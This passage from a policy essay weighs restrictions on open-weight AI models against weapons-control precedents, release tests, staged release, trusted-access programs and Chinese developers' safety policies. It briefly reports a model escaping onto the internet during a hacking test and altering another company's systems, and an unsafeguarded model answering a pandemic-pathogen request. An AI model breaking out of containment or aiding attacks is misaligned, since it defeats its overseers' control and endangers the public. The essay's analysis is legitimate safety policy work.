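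In 2024 the Biden administration announced rules that would send more experiments to special review, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules had support from both sides. Lipsitch gave them an A minus, and Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who had warned about obstructing useful research, welcomed them (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). In May 2025, a day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to replace them and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function work. The deadlines for the replacement passed without a new policy, according to Reason (2025).

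The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that has one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent board must review any project that might have such an outcome, normally within 90 days. It can use a 30-day procedure for emergencies and national security. The ban covers only federal funding, and the administration acknowledges that stopping all such research would require further legislation.

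The policy says it does not prohibit the development of medicines and vaccines. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) nevertheless fears that its broad definitions and high penalties will weaken the response to outbreaks. A researcher whose experiment unexpectedly becomes prohibited work must stop and report it within 24 hours. One who fails to recognize and report it can lose up to five years of federal funding, so a cautious scientist might avoid lawful projects too.

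Supporters of tighter controls also have doubts about the wording. Lipsitch said agencies could apply the policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The timetable is also unclear, because one section gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance and another gives them 180.

The projects that the 2025 order stopped show how far such a ban can reach. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the 40 projects suspended that year will stay suspended for now, and that about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, but it kills more than a million people a year. The outcomes the new policy prohibits include resistance to treatment, which tuberculosis researchers have good reason to study.

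In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, asks critics for one example of dangerous gain-of-function research that helped produce a test, drug or vaccine. The question is fair, because defenders would lose little if the prohibited experiments had never helped them. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that gain-of-function research provides knowledge essential to detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson replies that they have confused the whole field with its dangerous part. The tuberculosis projects suggest that officials can also have trouble separating the two.

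### What the United States knew about Soviet weapons

President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969 but kept a defensive program. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It lets members keep biological agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, but it has no inspectors to check how they use the agents.

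The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons program. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, which could have made some of the West's medical defenses useless.

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the United States suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists, including Matthew Meselson of Harvard, found that explanation believable. Meselson later led the research that traced the outbreak to a military site. During the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention but had little proof.

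In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a Soviet biological weapons program about ten times as large as Western governments had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-ranking official, confirmed this after he moved to the United States in 1992.

Historians of the program mostly attribute this ignorance to Soviet secrecy and weak intelligence. Satellites could photograph a building but could not show whether the people inside were making vaccines or weapons, and Western agencies had very few informants. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who questioned Pasechnik, also blamed what he called "nuclear blindness", by which he meant that officials were so preoccupied with nuclear weapons that they did not take biological ones seriously.

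The timing also suggests that the end of American weapons work was not the main cause. In 1964, when the United States still had its own offensive program, an American intelligence estimate found no firm evidence of a Soviet one. The Soviet Union made the opposite mistake while running the largest biological weapons program in history. Alibek wrote that until he toured the old American sites in December 1991, he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their program.

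The ban may still have contributed. Once the United States stopped making biological weapons, fewer of its scientists knew what a weapons program looked like, and intelligence agencies had less reason to employ them. If the program had continued, American weapons scientists might also have thought about engineered bacteria sooner. But they could not have learned what was happening inside a closed Soviet institute just from knowing what the technology could do.

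This case therefore only weakly supports the claim that a ban on open-weight models would leave defenders ignorant. The Soviet program was secret, while researchers in London or Singapore can download Kimi K3, test it and publish the results. The program was more like a powerful model that a government trains and never releases. American defenders would know no more about that model if they could use open ones.

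Defenders who try to learn about a secret weapon can also look like attackers. Between 1997 and 2000, the CIA paid for Project Clear Vision, in which contractors built and tested copies of a small Soviet biological bomb to see how well it worked. *The New York Times* revealed the project in 2001. Officials considered it defensive, but some experts thought it violated the Biological Weapons Convention, whose exception for protective work covers biological agents and does not mention bombs.

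### How the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts defenders

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much more detailed exemption and inspectors to enforce it. Its members may not develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons. The convention defines these mainly by purpose, because many toxic chemicals also have industrial uses. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

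Protection against chemical weapons is one of the permitted purposes. A country may make small amounts of even the most dangerous listed chemicals to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes, under four main conditions:

- It may never have more than one tonne of them in total. The United States once declared a stockpile of about 28,000 tonnes.
- It has to do most of the production at a single small facility that it declares to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors.
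- It may transfer the chemicals only to other members, for permitted purposes, and usually has to give 30 days' notice.
- It has to report every year on its national program for protection.

The exemption proved useful in March 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The hospital at first suspected an opioid overdose. Scientists at Porton Down, a nearby government defense laboratory, identified a nerve agent from the Novichok group, and the convention's experts confirmed the result in April. The hospital needed a laboratory that could quickly share its knowledge of nerve agents, but it did not need to keep the agents itself.

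The poisoning also showed the limits of the ban. Britain blamed Russia, which had announced less than six months earlier that it had destroyed its declared stockpile. Russia denied responsibility. Novichok agents were not on the convention's lists at the time, but using one as a weapon was still illegal because the ban depends on what a chemical is for. Members added them to the lists in 2019.

Porton Down is the best evidence here that a strict ban can avoid harming defenders. A few specialists there handled the dangerous material, and doctors elsewhere benefited from their knowledge. The same arrangement could work for some research on AI models. A government laboratory could test whether a model gives dangerous advice about biology and tell hospitals what it found.

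Exempting one small facility in each country would work less well for hacking. One laboratory can test an antidote that will help patients everywhere, but testing one hospital's network reveals little about the weaknesses in another's. Thousands of security teams would need to use the model themselves or hire someone who could, and an exemption covering so many people would be much harder to police.

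Quantity limits like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention can keep a laboratory from holding enough nerve agent to supply an army, but they would not work for model weights, because a single copy can be duplicated and sent anywhere in the world. An exemption for weights would have to depend on who may hold them and how securely they keep them.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

Controls on biological and chemical weapons work best on physical things. An attacker has to obtain a pathogen or the ingredients of a poison, store them safely and have the skill to use them. Each step gives a supplier or an inspector a chance to notice, as Harris's supplier did. A person who downloads a model's weights may never deal with anyone who could become suspicious, and license conditions are a poor substitute for these checks. Meta's license prohibited military use of its open-weight models,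 but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for that anyway, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

The 2026 research policy makes the same distinction between physical and digital work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a foreign institution or country of concern is involved. The prohibition applies when someone proposes to make a dangerous agent. An American laboratory that downloaded a Chinese model would probably not break the rule on foreign involvement, which concerns where the research takes place and who does it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology through a new group of agencies. The policy is dated four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

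Officials are also tightening control over the materials. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* summarizes an NIH notice from November 2026 that will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic genetic material, and the laboratory machines that make it, from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy. The deadline is July 2027 for the material and October 2027 for the machines. This screening works regardless of which AI model an attacker has used, but it does nothing against hacking.

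The select-agent program also monitors relatively few people. Its inspectors can visit about 400 facilities and check the records of 13,000 people. Nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a popular open-weight model, and an inspector who found one copy would not know how many others existed. Advanced chips are easier to track than copies of a model, so controls on training would resemble the chemical controls more closely than a ban on using published weights would.

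A temporary restriction also harms defenders less in biology than in hacking, because vaccines take so long to develop. A month without a model is a small part of a vaccine project that takes years, but a security team could miss many chances to find and repair flaws in that time.

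## Release tests, delays and exemptions for defenders

A government could limit the most dangerous open-weight models without banning the rest. It could require safety tests before release, delay publication, rely on trusted access for vetted defenders, or ban some models but exempt researchers and defenders. The table shows a typical version of each rule.

| Rule | Who decides | What triggers it | What happens to a model that fails | Who is most likely to be left out |
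|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | A regulator and its approved testers | Ability above a set level | The developer changes it or keeps the weights private | Small developers of very capable models |
| Delayed or staged release | The developer or a regulator | An ability that other open models lack | The delay continues | Defenders who cannot install fixes in time |
| Trusted access | The developer, sometimes with the government | The developer withholds an ability from the public | Only vetted users get it | Small organizations, foreign defenders and volunteers |
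| Ban with exemptions | A regulator | A place on a list or a test score | Only exempt users may run it | Defenders without a permit or their own hardware |

### Tests before release

In the July statement Anthropic published, Amodei proposes mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, whether its weights are open or closed. Alignment risks come from a model acting against its developer's intentions. Amodei does not specify who would run the tests or what score would pass.

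MacCarthy wrote in August that the US government's voluntary review program apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a hacking test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, so the program would not review the one version that Meta could never withdraw.

MacCarthy argues that mandatory tests have no force unless the government bans models that fail. For an American developer, such a ban would block publication of a single model, and courts would probably accept that more readily than a general ban. The developer could retrain the model and try again, or offer it only as a hosted service. A foreign developer could ignore the result and publish, and officials could then do little more than keep the model off American hosts.

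Some critics call release tests pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards after it passes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy, who recounts this, does not report whether the instructions would have worked, and replies to the critics that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the model by what it can do without them.

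Even good tests will miss some dangerous models. If a test catches 90% of them and its errors are independent, the chance of it catching ten out of ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A developer can withdraw a closed model that the test missed, but not an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends that extra scrutiny start at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed ones. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open weights, so a regulator would have to start without an accepted passing score.

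Exempting weaker models would spare most small companies the cost of testing, but the number of altered models would still be a problem. Qwen alone has 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Testing them all at one a day would take about 415 years. A regulator could test only the original model and any derivative with new dangerous skills, but it would depend on the makers of those derivatives to report them.

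A fixed threshold could also turn into a ban over time. If the limit stayed at the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, nearly every leading open model would soon exceed it. Regulators could raise the limit as defenders repair their software, and under the framework, the acceptable level of risk depends partly on society's resilience. But they would have little reason to raise it, because voters would blame them for an attack that used a model they had approved, while few people would notice if a useful model never came out.

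### Weights that resist misuse

Strong open models could pass stricter tests if developers knew how to remove dangerous abilities permanently. Casper and colleagues review several methods, of which the most promising is still filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes only a narrow topic or examples of bad behavior.

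Casper and colleagues suspect that how well filtering works depends on the details of the method, which would explain why OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss achieved so little. But developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes their methods hard to compare.

Someone who already has a dangerous paper could still give it to a filtered model and ask for help understanding it, although the model would probably be less useful than one trained on the field. Filtering also withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers, who could use an unfiltered version under a trusted access program if the developer trained one.

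Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so training a model to resist tampering can only make tampering more expensive. That might still be worthwhile, because most amateurs could not afford to remove a model's safeguards if it cost a million dollars instead of a few thousand. But one person with the money could do it and post the altered weights for everyone else.

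Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training. The general idea is to concentrate some kinds of knowledge in one part of a model, which the developer can then leave out of the published version. Amodei calls the research promising but gives no results. No current method would let a regulator assume that a very capable open model will stay safe after a determined attacker has altered it.

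### Delayed and staged release

A developer that cannot make a model safe to publish can at least give defenders time to prepare. In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a few testers, then offers it as a hosted service, and finally publishes the weights. It can stop at any point if people misuse the model in ways it did not expect. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai also warned organizations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights.

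The delay has to be long enough for defenders to install fixes, but it loses its value once attackers can find the same flaws with other models. These two requirements are becoming harder to reconcile. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives software makers 30 days, down from 90, before Anthropic makes a serious flaw public. The change applies to reports it sends from January 2027. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic is seeing different models rediscover the same flaws more often and no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months.

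Some of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported were already past the old 90-day deadline, and the company expects fixes for critical infrastructure to take longer than 30 days. A delay of a month or two would therefore help a browser maker far more than a hospital with old equipment, and it would help even less against a biological attack.

A delay also needs an end, or it becomes a ban. Under a Manhattan Institute proposal, American developers would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed independent tests. In return, they would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security and on preventing distillation. The institute concedes that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Older models would pass most easily, because defenders would have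 had the most time to prepare for them, but customers would want them least.

### Trusted access and Project Glasswing

The best-documented example of trusted access is Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised participants up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. In June, as the program grew to about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, Glasswing would have reached about 0.2%.

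In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger program with three tiers (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). To check the filters for each tier, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attacks five times each.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may join | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Security teams, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 4 of 50 |
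| Red Team Access | The same, plus simulated attacks on systems the member may test | Organizations only | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized Access | Testing high-risk systems such as power grids | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government, including Glasswing's members | About 68% |

With no safeguards, the model's success rate was 68%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Without access to the program, none of its attempts succeeded, because the filters blocked each one at the first request. The filters on the lowest tier therefore stop most attacks, but the test does not show how often they also block legitimate defensive work.

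Defense Access covers the kind of work that hosted models refused to do for Hugging Face in July. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic found about 5,500 more by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were serious. Developers had released over 9,300 patches by October, or about seven for every 100 flaws, according to figures in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), though one patch can fix several flaws. The partners' figures come from only 33 organizations, and Anthropic thinks the full number of flaws is at least five times higher.

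The public record for open-source software looks worse. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity found that Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws by November 2 but only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Anthropic had never reported most of the possible flaws to maintainers, so dividing fixes by possible flaws would understate the share of reported flaws that maintainers fixed. Anthropic had reported about 5,100 of the flaws that remained after it removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of those had a listed fix. The list probably misses some fixes, because Garrity found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic.

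More reports can also mean more work for volunteers. When Garrity wrote, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. The company now offers open-source projects free scans and proposes patches, which should help more than reports alone.

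The program still leaves out some defenders. It requires a paid plan, although maintainers can apply for six free months, and a student who has never reported a flaw would struggle to qualify. Foreign defenders can take part. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But the US government helps vet the top tier, and its June order was aimed at foreign nationals. A hospital in another country might reasonably want an open-weight model as a backup, so trusted access works better alongside open models than as a replacement for them.

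### A ban with exemptions

A ban with exemptions would deny the model to everyone except people with permission. Congress could exempt anyone doing genuine research or defense, or only people who register.

Defenders would not have to apply for an exemption based on purpose, which suits volunteers and students. But attackers can claim the same purpose, and vague wording may deter cautious companies, as it did when Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo. Registration would tell companies clearly whether they are exempt and give inspectors a list to check, though that list would be far longer than the one for nerve agents.

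Neither kind of exemption would help much if nobody could supply the model. If a hospital had permission to run GLM-5.3 but lacked suitable chips, it would still need a cloud company to host the model. The law would have to let hosts serve exempt customers, and the hosts would have to check who qualified. Many hosts would probably drop the model instead, since exempt customers would be a small market.

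Officials could readily grant permits for a model that is already public, because attackers abroad would have it anyway, so a copy leaked from an American hospital would add almost no danger. Strict storage rules make sense only for unpublished weights.

### What Chinese developers and Beijing are doing

American tests and delays would achieve little if Chinese developers kept publishing stronger models without similar checks. In 2025, *Beyond the Binary* found no common standard for releasing weights, so one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous. That December, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the technical documentation for DeepSeek V3.2. The research firm SemiAnalysis later found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

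DeepSeek published a summary of a new policy on December 3, 2026. It will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* sets out three levels:

- L1 models are weaker in the area than the best open-weight models. DeepSeek may publish the weights after a safety assessment.
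- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight models but trail the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyze and reduce the risks, and an internal ethics committee has to approve publication.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. The committee may approve publication only if a written assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek plans to test models without the filters used on its hosted service, and approval to host a model will not include permission to publish its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). If an L3 model fails, the company can delay it, substitute another version or limit some of its abilities, Inc. Russia reports. DeepSeek is also considering staged release for L2 models.

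This is a substantial change from July, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models (АиФ, *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, 2026). But DeepSeek will judge its own models, and outside experts will join the committee only by invitation. Actualno reports that DeepSeek's definitions of unacceptable risk rest mainly on expert judgment. The company has not yet named a model it will withhold.

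The levels are also relative to other models, so a model with the same hacking ability would drop from L3 to L2 as closed models improve, and to L1 after a competitor published something better. Unless the basic safety assessment is strict, the policy may only delay the release of dangerous abilities. A delay would still help protect against hacking, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws.

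Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba have weakened hacking skills or withheld weights on a model-by-model basis. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from training data is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk.

Beijing may make some of this caution compulsory. Its draft export ban from October covers AI tools that can attack government networks, military targets or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Unlike Washington, Beijing could enforce such rules against Chinese developers.

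If China restricted exports of its AI models, its state hackers could still use them at home. American defenders could then face attacks that use models they can't run or test. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly regards its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets.

### What a US ban would add

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models, a US ban would have little effect on the most dangerous ones. It would still cover models already published, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Attackers abroad would keep their copies of these, but American defenders would lose theirs and have fewer new models to replace them with.

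Restrictions would matter more if one developer broke with the others, for example by publishing a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If a law were already in place, officials could order American hosts to remove the model that day, whereas without one they might have to stretch older powers or wait for Congress. But the law would only need to let officials act against a model that failed a test, which is a much narrower power than a ban on all Chinese or all open-weight models.

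A broad ban could also discourage foreign developers from cooperating with American safety tests. Amodei says that safety tests would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them. MacCarthy wants to make access to the American market conditional on meeting US safety rules, which would give Washington something to offer in talks with China. A developer that would be banned regardless of its results would have no commercial reason to take an American test. Market access gives Washington only limited leverage over a company that gives its models away, because such a company earns less from American users than one that sells access, but a blanket ban would give up most of that leverage.

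American defenders would lose access to the newest Chinese models whether the US government banned them or Chinese developers stopped publishing them. In either case, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely more on American open models such as Amazon's Ergo, and any rule that delayed those models would harm defenders more than it would today.
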